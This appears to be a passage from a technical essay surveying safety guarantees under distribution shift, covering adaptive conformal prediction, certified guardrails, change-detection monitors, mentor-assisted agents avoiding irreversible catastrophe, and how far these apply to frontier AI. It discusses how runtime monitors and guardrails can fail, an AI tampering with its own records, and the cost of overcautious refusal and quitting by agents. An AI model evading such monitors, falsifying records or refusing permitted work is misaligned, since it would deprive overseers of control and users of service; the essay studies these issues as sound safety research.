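Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of daily volatility for 12 stocks. A version with a fixed α_t failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed near 90% coverage. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so ten misses in a row would lower the measured coverage by less than two percentage points.

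### A run of 222 misses

Suppose the robot's forecasts are almost exact for 1,800 trips. Every outcome falls inside even a very narrow range, so α_t climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the range shrinks to almost nothing. Then the city closes a bridge, and every trip takes far longer than forecast. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, so it takes about 222 misses in a row to bring α_t back to 0 if the operator keeps using the same 99 past errors.

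The error rate over all 2,022 trips is 11%, close to the target, but over the last 222 trips it is 100%. At ten trips a day, the robot's ranges would be wrong for three weeks.

A larger step shortens the run and also tightens the bound on the average:

| Step size γ | Easy rounds that raise α_t from 0.1 to 1 | Misses that bring it back to 0 | Largest gap from 10% after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
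| 0.001 | 9,000 | 1,111 | 9.0 points |
| 0.005 | 1,800 | 222 | 1.8 points |
| 0.05 | 180 | 22 | 0.19 points |

But large steps make the sets erratic. With a step of 0.05 and α_t at 0.1, three misses in a row produce a set that includes everything. With a step of 10, nine of every ten sets either are empty or include everything.

A forecaster could even ignore the data and repeatedly give nine sets containing every possible outcome, followed by one empty set. The error rate would be exactly 10% over every ten rounds, but the sets would be useless. A long-run error rate is therefore no evidence that the forecasts are good, and a developer who reports one should also report how wide the sets were.

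### Choosing the step without knowing the drift

The theory in the 2021 paper suggests making the step proportional to the square root of the drift, measured by how far the ideal α_t moves each round. If the drift is 100 times as fast, the step should be ten times as large. The developer doesn't know the drift, so later methods choose the step during deployment.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) describes an algorithm that runs copies of the rule in parallel, each with a different step size. Other learners do the same with learning rates to keep dynamic regret low. In each round the algorithm picks one copy at random, favouring those with low losses. For a 10% target, the loss when α_t is too high is nine times the loss when it is too low by the same amount, because a high α_t leads to misses. The algorithm also spreads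 a small part of the weight evenly over all copies, so a copy that did badly in stable conditions can become the likely pick soon after they end.

The paper describes the method as "not completely parameter free" because it replaces the step with two other settings, but a developer can choose both without knowing anything about the shift. The method controls errors over short periods as well as in the long run, though its bound for each period still depends on how much the ideal α_t changes during that period.

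An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues gives old and recent performance similar weight. It can settle on a good step if the drift is steady, but may react slowly when a long quiet period ends abruptly. Gibbs and Candès also discuss an objection from Bastani and colleagues that the original rule may reach its target by alternating between sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès report evidence that their newer method does not do this.

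Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, identify another cause of delay. The past errors that determine the width of a set come from older versions of the forecasting model, and the usual methods never recalculate them. Jun and Ohn recalculate every error in a recent window whenever a new outcome arrives. In their tests, this made the sets up to about 30% narrower than existing methods did, with coverage close to the target. The method is practical only for models such as kernel ridge regression, where a short formula gives the effect of leaving out one case. A large neural network would have to be retrained repeatedly.

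### The price of a tighter promise

A developer who doesn't know whether conditions will change might want protection against change and good performance if nothing changes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, proved in November how far these aims conflict. They consider promises of the form:

after any number of rounds T, the observed error rate is within κT^(−β) of the target.

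A larger β makes the guarantee tighter. To measure its drawback, they assume that the data are stable, with independent cases from one distribution. An ideal forecaster who knew that distribution could give sets with exactly a 10% chance of a miss in every round. They count the rounds in which the outcome is a hit for either the ideal forecaster or the actual one and a miss for the other.

Gui and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable loss grows like √T when β is at most 1/2, and like T^β when β is larger. In the first case, the promise doesn't affect the rate, because any method needs about √T disagreements just to learn the distribution.

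The change comes at β = 1/2 because even the ideal forecaster's number of misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3√T, or 300 after a million rounds. If κ is 1/2 and β is 0.3, the promise allows about 7,900 misses more or fewer than expected over those rounds, so it rarely interferes. If β is 0.7, it allows only about 32, so the method must repeatedly replace good sets to stay within the limit.

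The method uses ordinary conformal prediction unless one more miss or one more hit could break the guarantee. It then gives a set containing every possible outcome to prevent a miss, or an empty set to prevent a hit. With β = 1 and κ = 1/2, it has to replace nine of every ten conformal sets this way, so it behaves almost like the forecaster who ignores the data.

A loose promise has a cost too, which appears when conditions are not stable. If a method has had as few misses as the promise allows, it can then miss many times in a row before reaching the upper limit. For a million rounds and κ = 1/2, ignoring constants in the third column:

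| β | Allowed gap from 10% | Disagreements on stable data | Longest run of misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 points | 1,000 | 17,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 points | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 points | 16,000 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.00005 points | 1,000,000 | 1 |

β = 1/2 is a sensible starting point for a designer who doesn't know whether conditions are stable. A smaller β permits much longer runs of misses without improving the rate on stable data. A larger β is justified only if long runs of misses would do more harm than frequent useless sets.

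Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step satisfies β = 1, with a larger κ, so its prediction sets keep fluctuating even if conditions stay the same. Shrinking the step over time helps, but for β = 0.5 the number of disagreements over T rounds still grows like T^0.75, or about 32,000 in a million rounds. In simulations with 250,000 rounds, the method of Gui and colleagues had fewer disagreements than the shrinking-step version for all three values of β they compared.

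The theorem shows how much worse a method performs when it keeps such a guarantee, but only on perfectly stable data. Gui and colleagues leave open how well a method can perform under drift while keeping the guarantee, which is probably the situation most developers are in.

### When a fixed certificate meets new conditions

Many developers fix a system's settings at release and certify them with a test sample. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to such certificates after conditions shift.

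Their systems sort requests to a virtual assistant and answer only when a confidence score is high enough. The target was for at least 90% of answers to be right.

The first kind of shift changed only the mix of requests. When requests that the assistant was never meant to handle rose to 30% of traffic, the share of right answers under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the test sample using the exact proportions of the new mix raised that share to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, the system answered 68.7% of requests but got only 86.7% of those right, below the target.

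The researchers then kept the requests the same but turned some of the confident right answers into wrong ones. Reweighting can't help here because the requests haven't changed. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with new labels brought the share of right answers back to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate, so the system declined every request.

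A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic was slow to detect these changes. It detected a shift with a severity of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If the probes include unlabelled traffic, about 100 of them had labels, and a shift of this size would add two or three errors to those.

A new certificate also takes time. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, a developer needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying that it is below 10%. An operator who labels 5% of 1,000 answers a week would need almost four weeks. If the share of novel tasks rises by ten percentage points a week, it will have risen by more than 35 points in that time. Certifying fifty groups of requests separately takes 450 labelled answers per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 per group if it is 9%.

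### A robot outside its calibrated range

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) tested a certified limit on unsafe actions by simulated robot arms. The control model proposes several actions by adding random noise to one, and a scorer picks the best. Another layer blocks that action if its predicted risk is above a calibrated threshold. The aim is for at most 5% of executed actions to be unsafe, which mostly means using too much force.

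They calibrated the threshold with noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20 and then raised the noise:

| Noise level | Median share of executed actions that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| Calibrated range | 2.7% |
| 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 0.22 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 11.2% |

At 0.25, the limit held in only 34% of the random splits of the data, down from 86% in the calibrated range. The robot also executed 84% of actions, up from 78%, so an operator who watched only how often it declined to act would have thought conditions had improved.

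The median stayed below 5% in tests with more random action choices, unfamiliar objects and a related set of tasks. It rose to 9.4% for a difficult task, handling a ketchup bottle, that was not in the risk predictor's training data. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range of conditions than the operator expects, which again requires some idea of how much conditions will change.

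The stated limit on unsafe executed actions also doesn't follow from the calibration formula, even without a shift. The formula limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot declined to act. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on that share allows 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe.

### Robust and adaptive monitors for vehicles

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares a robust monitor with an adaptive one. Both forecast a simulated car's distance from obstacles over the next five time steps, subtract a margin for forecast error, and raise an alarm if the result is too small. The robust monitor uses robust conformal prediction, which sets the margin in advance to cover every distribution within a fixed distance, much like an ambiguity set.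 The adaptive monitor adjusts its margin with the rule of Gibbs and Candès.

For 90% coverage, the robust method can allow only for shifts below 0.1. The researchers set this allowance to 0.08 for one car and 0.03 for the other, but the estimated shift exceeded 0.1 in every setting. The robust guarantee therefore did not apply, and coverage fell below the target. The adaptive monitor's average coverage stayed within its theoretical limits.

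A third version also retrained the forecasting model on cases with large errors. The table gives the share of collisions each monitor predicted, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct:

| Change in conditions | Robust | Adaptive | Adaptive with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 distance readings missing | 45%, 87% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Noisy distance readings | 63%, 87% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
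| Five other cars instead of one | 77%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The adaptive monitor predicted only 56% of collisions when readings were missing, even though its coverage guarantee held. Coverage counts every time step equally, so the errors can be concentrated in the few steps before a crash. Retraining solved most of this problem, but the coverage theorem does not guarantee how well retraining will work.

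The guarantee is also loose over short drives. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, the rule allows up to 21 misses more than expected. A 200-step drive could therefore have up to 41 misses, a miss rate of about 20%.

### Detecting change by betting

A monitor that checks for change after every case has many chances to raise a false alarm. Test martingales limit the total probability of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game against the claim that nothing has changed.

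Each new case receives a p-value, which is roughly the share of cases with a forecast error at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bettor who starts with $1 and expects unusually large errors can place bets that multiply the money by 1.5 − p each round. This factor averages 1 while conditions are stable, so the game is fair and the probability of ever multiplying the starting money by c is at most 1/c. If conditions never change, an alarm set to sound when the money reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding.

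If a change pushes every p-value close to 0, the money grows by half each round and passes $100 after 12 rounds. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, reaching $100 takes about 21 rounds. But a bettor who makes the same bet throughout a quiet period typically loses about 4% a round. After 1,000 quiet rounds, even the first kind of change would take about 123 rounds to detect. Prinster and colleagues limit these losses by dividing the money between betting on low values, betting on high values and not betting.

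An ordinary test martingale also reacts to harmless changes. If a hospital starts to see more young patients, whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict, the test may trigger unnecessary retraining. WATCH therefore runs two tests, one on the inputs alone and one on the forecast errors. When the first detects a change, WATCH reweights the old cases to resemble the new inputs. If the second test still raises an alarm, the shift in inputs was probably too large for reweighting to correct. An alarm from the second test alone suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

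In tests on three datasets where the right answers changed, this method raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases. A method that tests the miss rate directly, with the same limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. The advantage was smaller when the researchers accepted occasional false alarms, and on a bicycle-hire dataset the two methods were about equally fast.

These delays depend on the size of the change. The limit of 1/c applies only to false alarms. No similar limit is possible for missed changes, because a small enough change looks almost the same as no change. For the weighted tests, the limit also requires that a new case may depend on the values of the earlier ones but not on their order. This condition fails for a robot whose next position depends on its latest one. Prinster and colleagues left the condition out of early versions of their theorem and added it after finding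 a counterexample with three observations.

### Late, missing and false feedback

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after each round on whether the outcome was inside the set. If that feedback arrives 1,000 rounds late, 1,000 misses can occur before the rule starts to respond. The vehicle monitor waits only five steps for feedback, until each forecast ends. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. A faulty sensor could corrupt both the forecast and the record used to correct it.

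Labelling only some cases slows detection in the same way. If an operator labels 5% of cases, a delay of 116 to 190 labelled cases becomes about 2,300 to 3,800 total cases. At 1,000 tasks a week, that takes between two and four weeks, which is longer than system A's guarantee lasts if the novel share rises by ten percentage points a week.

False feedback is harder to correct, because the proof covers only recorded errors. Suppose staff record half of all misses as hits. The rule then keeps the recorded error rate near 10%, while the true rate settles near 20%. More data won't reveal the difference unless someone checks the records against what happened.

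## Can a system adapt safely when one failure is irreversible?

Guarantees of low regret or a steady long-run error rate allow occasional failures, because good results later can offset them. Such guarantees are acceptable when the failure is a delivery robot arriving late, but not when the robot kills someone, because no number of perfect trips afterwards can make up for a death.

A small average risk also builds up over time. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To keep the total risk over those steps to 5%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.005%.

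A learner may not be safe even if its average risk per step shrinks to zero as runs get longer. Suppose the risk at each step is 1/√T over a run of T steps, which matches the usual √T rate for regret. The risk per step is then 10% in a run of 100 steps and 1% in a run of 10,000, but the chance of surviving the whole run falls from about 1 in 38,000 to practically zero.

To learn from a mistake, a system must also survive it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. A learner that tries the wrong one finds out which was right, but can no longer use the knowledge. Some definitions of regret miss this loss because they compare the learner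 only with the best it could do from its current state. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so a learner there incurs no regret under these definitions.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for example because someone periodically resets the system. Other work assumes that the learner already knows which actions are dangerous, or knows one safe way to behave. A third approach lets the learner ask for help.

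### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent with a mentor, such as a human operator. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability.

The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Its total regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as runs get longer.

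An answer is useful later only if it says something about similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption "local generalization":

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Using the mentor's action from a situation one unit away therefore adds at most L to the probability of catastrophe.

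This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the edges but carries a 0.005% risk in the middle. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so an answer in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

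Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and picks the wrong action in about half of them. It therefore takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps, at an average risk of 0.0025% per step, which leaves about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding disaster. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret of any algorithm approaches 1, the maximum. Knowing L and every situation in advance doesn't help.

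### When both regret and questions vanish

The proof needs more and more sections as runs get longer, so the mentor's possible policies become ever more complex. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting that complexity. The agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of these conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This means that a learner told the right answer after each step can keep its mistakes to d, even if an adversary picks the situations.
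- The class has a finite VC dimension, and no set of situations is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which it updates with the answers to occasional random questions. It also asks whenever no earlier answer recommending the same action comes from a situation within a distance ε. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes and the distance rule limits the cost of each one, so the total extra risk is at most:

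L × ε × number of mistakes

Suppose that when the delivery robot reuses an answer from another road, each degree of temperature difference between the roads adds at most one percentage point of risk. The robot asks the operator when the nearest suitable answer is more than 0.1 degrees away. If it departs from the operator's choice 20 times, the extra risk over the whole run is at most 2 percentage points.

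The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in worlds where an action can make some states permanently unreachable. If an agent's total extra risk of leaving the mentor's path is q, it loses at most about q × T in reward over T steps. As q goes to zero, so does the average loss per step.

The main difficulty is the number of questions. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants:

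| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Length of run at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

The bound on extra risk falls at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected before deployment could considerably reduce the number of questions.

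Drift makes the robot ask the mentor for help more often. If temperatures climb steadily by 0.001 degrees per run, the robot leaves the range covered by earlier answers and has to ask about once every hundred runs. At 0.01 degrees per run, it has to ask about once every ten. The first of the two conditions allows situations to change at any speed, but both require the mentor's policy to stay fixed. If a new law makes an old answer wrong, the robot may keep using that answer on roads it classifies as familiar.

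### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The agent also needs an exact measure of similarity. Plaut gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to rate the two spots as very different. The robot that fails suddenly at 50 °C poses the same problem.

The experiments in Plaut's 2026 research agenda suggest that present methods are far from exact. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was placed at random, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

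Plaut and colleagues then let the agent hand control to an expert. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. The two best rules were to ask when the agent gave a low probability to its preferred action, and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Under the second rule, help tended to come when a level was taking too long. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm; if the wrong goal were deadly, help would often come too late.

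A language model's probability for its own answer is another possible signal. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, chat models' probabilities didn't match how often they were right, but answers with higher probabilities were correct more often. A developer could use these probabilities to rank cases by risk, but couldn't use them directly to enforce a 0.1% risk limit.

### Letting language-model agents quit

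In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tested a simpler kind of caution, which is quitting the task. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools. The standard instructions asked for the next action or a final answer and didn't mention quitting. One variant added that the agent could quit at any time. A more specific variant told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely.

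Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The short reminder raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The specific instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. For the proprietary models, the gain in safety averaged 0.64, though some also lost more helpfulness.

This is a large gain from a few sentences of text. But Plaut acknowledges that a general reminder about safety might have worked as well, which the experiment didn't test. The result is also an average over 144 tasks, so it doesn't show whether the worst outcomes became rarer.

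### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can also be cautious in how it plans. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that starts with a large set of world models, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β, for example 95%.
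2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models.
3. It chooses the plan for which this worst case is best.
4. It hands the decision to a mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

This resembles distributionally robust optimization, except that the designer sets the size of the set as a probability instead of a distance.

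Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety result covers any event E that has never happened before, within a chosen limit on how hard E is to compute. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most:

(1 − β) / v

Here v is the prior probability of a "doom model", which matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the doom model and the true model fit the data equally well. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks.

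The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, which helps guard against unforeseen disasters. But the designer can't calculate v, and the β needed to limit the risk depends on it. If v is 1 in 100,000, keeping the risk to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. The theorem also doesn't apply if the true world is missing from the models.

The method is also impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter do show that a pessimistic agent need not copy its mentor. When a mentor flips a coin between two harmless actions with different rewards, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

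### Checking each action for harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning in a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its estimated risk is too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

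Giving every conceivable theory a veto would block everything, so the guardrail consults only plausible ones. A theory qualifies if its current probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every step is at most the highest estimate among these theories, provided that:

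α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The proof uses the same mathematics as the betting game for detecting change. When the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The guarantee fails if the guardrail assigns the true theory a prior probability of zero. Suppose harm occurs half the time, but the guardrail includes only two theories, which put the rate at 30% and 70%. The probability it assigns to each theory then swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Whenever the 30% theory's probability is close to 1, the guardrail underestimates the risk, and more data doesn't prevent this.

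The guardrail was tested on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, where too high a reward caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action, because 25 actions at 10% risk leave only a 7% chance of survival.

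In another test with large values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem required. This overall result came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

### When the change comes before the evidence

Neither the pessimistic agent nor the guardrail requires a known drift rate, and both allow for a changing world. But the change has to be part of a theory with a nonzero prior, so the developer still makes assumptions about its speed when choosing the prior.

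Suppose a robot crosses the same bridge every day. One theory, with a prior of 99%, is that the bridge never collapses. Another 1,000 theories share the remaining 1% equally, and each predicts a collapse at a different crossing. The bridge will collapse at the 500th crossing. After 499 safe crossings, the true theory still has a probability of only about 1 in 100,000, because so far it has made the same predictions as the theory that the bridge never collapses.

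A 95% guarantee requires α below 5 in 10 million. At that setting, the theory that the next crossing is fatal is always enough to block it, so the guardrail blocks even the first crossing. If α is 1 in 10,000 instead, the guardrail allows every crossing, including the 500th. In this example, the developer has to choose between a useless robot and an unprotected one, and more safe crossings won't improve the options.

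Warning signs would help. Suppose the bridge develops cracks, and each reading from a crack sensor is three times as likely under the true theory as under the theory that the bridge is sound. With α at 1 in 10,000, three readings are enough to give the true theory a veto. An agent that waits until collapse is the more probable theory needs 11 readings. Caution therefore helps if the bridge weakens over a week of daily readings, but not if it gives way overnight.

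Faulty records can also hide a change. If harm goes unrecorded, the data will fit a theory that predicts the records better than a theory that predicts what really happens. Bengio and colleagues point out that while the records are still accurate, a cautious enough set of theories contains both. The guardrail could then treat a first attempt to tamper with the records as a harm. It would have to block that attempt, because the evidence may be misleading afterwards.

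### Mentors who are slow, wrong or equally lost

Mentors have limited time, and new situations tend to arrive together. Suppose a system handles 1,000 tasks a week and asks its mentors about every novel one, and they can answer 100 questions a week. They can keep up until 10% of tasks are novel. If the share of novel tasks starts at 5%, it reaches that limit in five weeks if it rises by one percentage point a week, but in half a week if it rises by ten.

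Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives, but stopping partway through a task, like abstaining, can be dangerous.

The agent's safety also depends on the mentor's. If the mentor has a 0.1% risk of disaster per step, an agent with no regret still has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to deploy the system. This is sensible, but a mentor's safety record comes from the old conditions. If a robot asks for help because of a flood, an operator who has driven safely for twenty years may never have seen one like it.

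Cohen and Hutter assume somewhat less about the mentor, who has to avoid causing the disaster but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan the agent makes. This is a real advantage over relying on a supervisor to step in, but it doesn't help if the agent asks the mentor to take over during the flood and the mentor drives into the water.

For cases without a mentor, Plaut describes a method by Liaw and Plaut (2026) in which the agent can always take a safe fallback that earns nothing. At first it acts only in situations close to familiar ones, where rewards can't yet have fallen far, and it stops acting in any region where the results are bad. The average loss goes to zero as runs get longer, but the proof assumes that rewards change smoothly and that all situations come independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover sudden disasters or drift.

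### What caution costs

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since even a large dataset may be consistent with simple theories that wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good.

A system that refuses too much can raise the total risk if people take the refused tasks elsewhere. Suppose a very cautious system refuses 40% of tasks and has a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 on the rest. A moderately cautious system refuses 5% and has a risk of 2 in 100,000 on the rest. An unguarded competitor accepts every task and has a risk of 10 in 100,000.

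| What users do with refused tasks | Disasters per 100,000 tasks, very cautious system | Disasters per 100,000 tasks, moderately cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Take them to the competitor | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The very cautious system is safer only if most refused tasks go undone. Plaut expects commercial pressure to lead companies to deploy agents even where nobody can supervise them, so a developer can't assume that a refused task will go undone. A regulator could change this by holding the competitor to the same risk limit. Without such a rule, the developer needs to find out what happens to refused tasks before deciding how cautious to make the system.

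## How far do these guarantees carry over to advanced AI?

Most of the guarantees compared so far depend on a measure of the distance between old and new situations, a limit on the speed of change, test results that reflect behavior in deployment, or surroundings that don't react to the system. All four are doubtful for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The methods can still contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting, if the case also specifies when it stops being valid.

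### A distance between tasks

The delivery robot's tests had a natural scale, temperature, but there is no such scale for the tasks of an AI agent that repairs software one day and negotiates with a supplier the next. Long tasks written in ordinary language almost never repeat word for word, so a sample of test tasks and a sample of deployment tasks usually have no task in common. From these samples alone, a developer can't tell whether the total variation distance between the two task distributions is close to 0 or close to 1. Wasserstein distance can treat similar tasks as close, but someone first has to decide how far apart any two tasks are.

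Task length is one candidate for measuring how far a task lies outside the range an AI agent was tested on. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use it to measure progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. If a developer has tested an agent on tasks of up to five hours, a 20-hour task is two doublings outside the tested range.

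However, equal steps on this scale are not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily with each doubling beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A radius of "one tenfold increase" would cover a small shift in the first case and a large one in the second.

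Task length also doesn't account for the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model that manages 33-hour tasks on benchmarks manages one-hour tasks inside OpenAI. A developer who treated the two kinds of task as equivalent would badly overstate the tested range.

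One likely reason is that benchmark designers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. Some newer models come close to METR's standard on such tasks, so this gap may not last.

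A horizon or a radius still makes sense for a narrow job whose kinds of task an operator can count, such as the routine and novel tasks of systems A and B. A general-purpose agent has no agreed list of kinds, so its developer can change the measured size of a shift by choosing a different list.

### A drift rate that is itself rising

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the older one.

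These figures describe the models rather than Δ, the drift rate of the situations a deployed system meets. Improvements in the models still affect Δ, because customers give better models longer tasks and attackers and competitors can use those models too. Suppose a developer in 2025 wanted a safety case to expire once horizons had quadrupled. Assuming a doubling every seven months, the developer would have set the expiry date 14 months ahead. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown almost 15-fold by that date.

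The earlier expiry calculation assumed steady drift, but the guarantees expire sooner if drift accelerates. If the novel share starts by rising 0.01 a week and this rate doubles every 3.6 months, system A's guarantee lasts about 13 weeks instead of 18, and system B's lasts about 21.5 instead of 36. B's larger margin also extends its guarantee by less than before, because drift is faster by the time the system uses up that margin.

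Forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd expected more progress than most people did, but still predicted a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

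Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar miss. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. Fast progress also makes progress harder to measure. METR's test suite had few tasks left that were hard enough, so the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

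The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons has held up better than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the date when a model reaches a given horizon, and any expiry date tied to that horizon, by more than four months either way.

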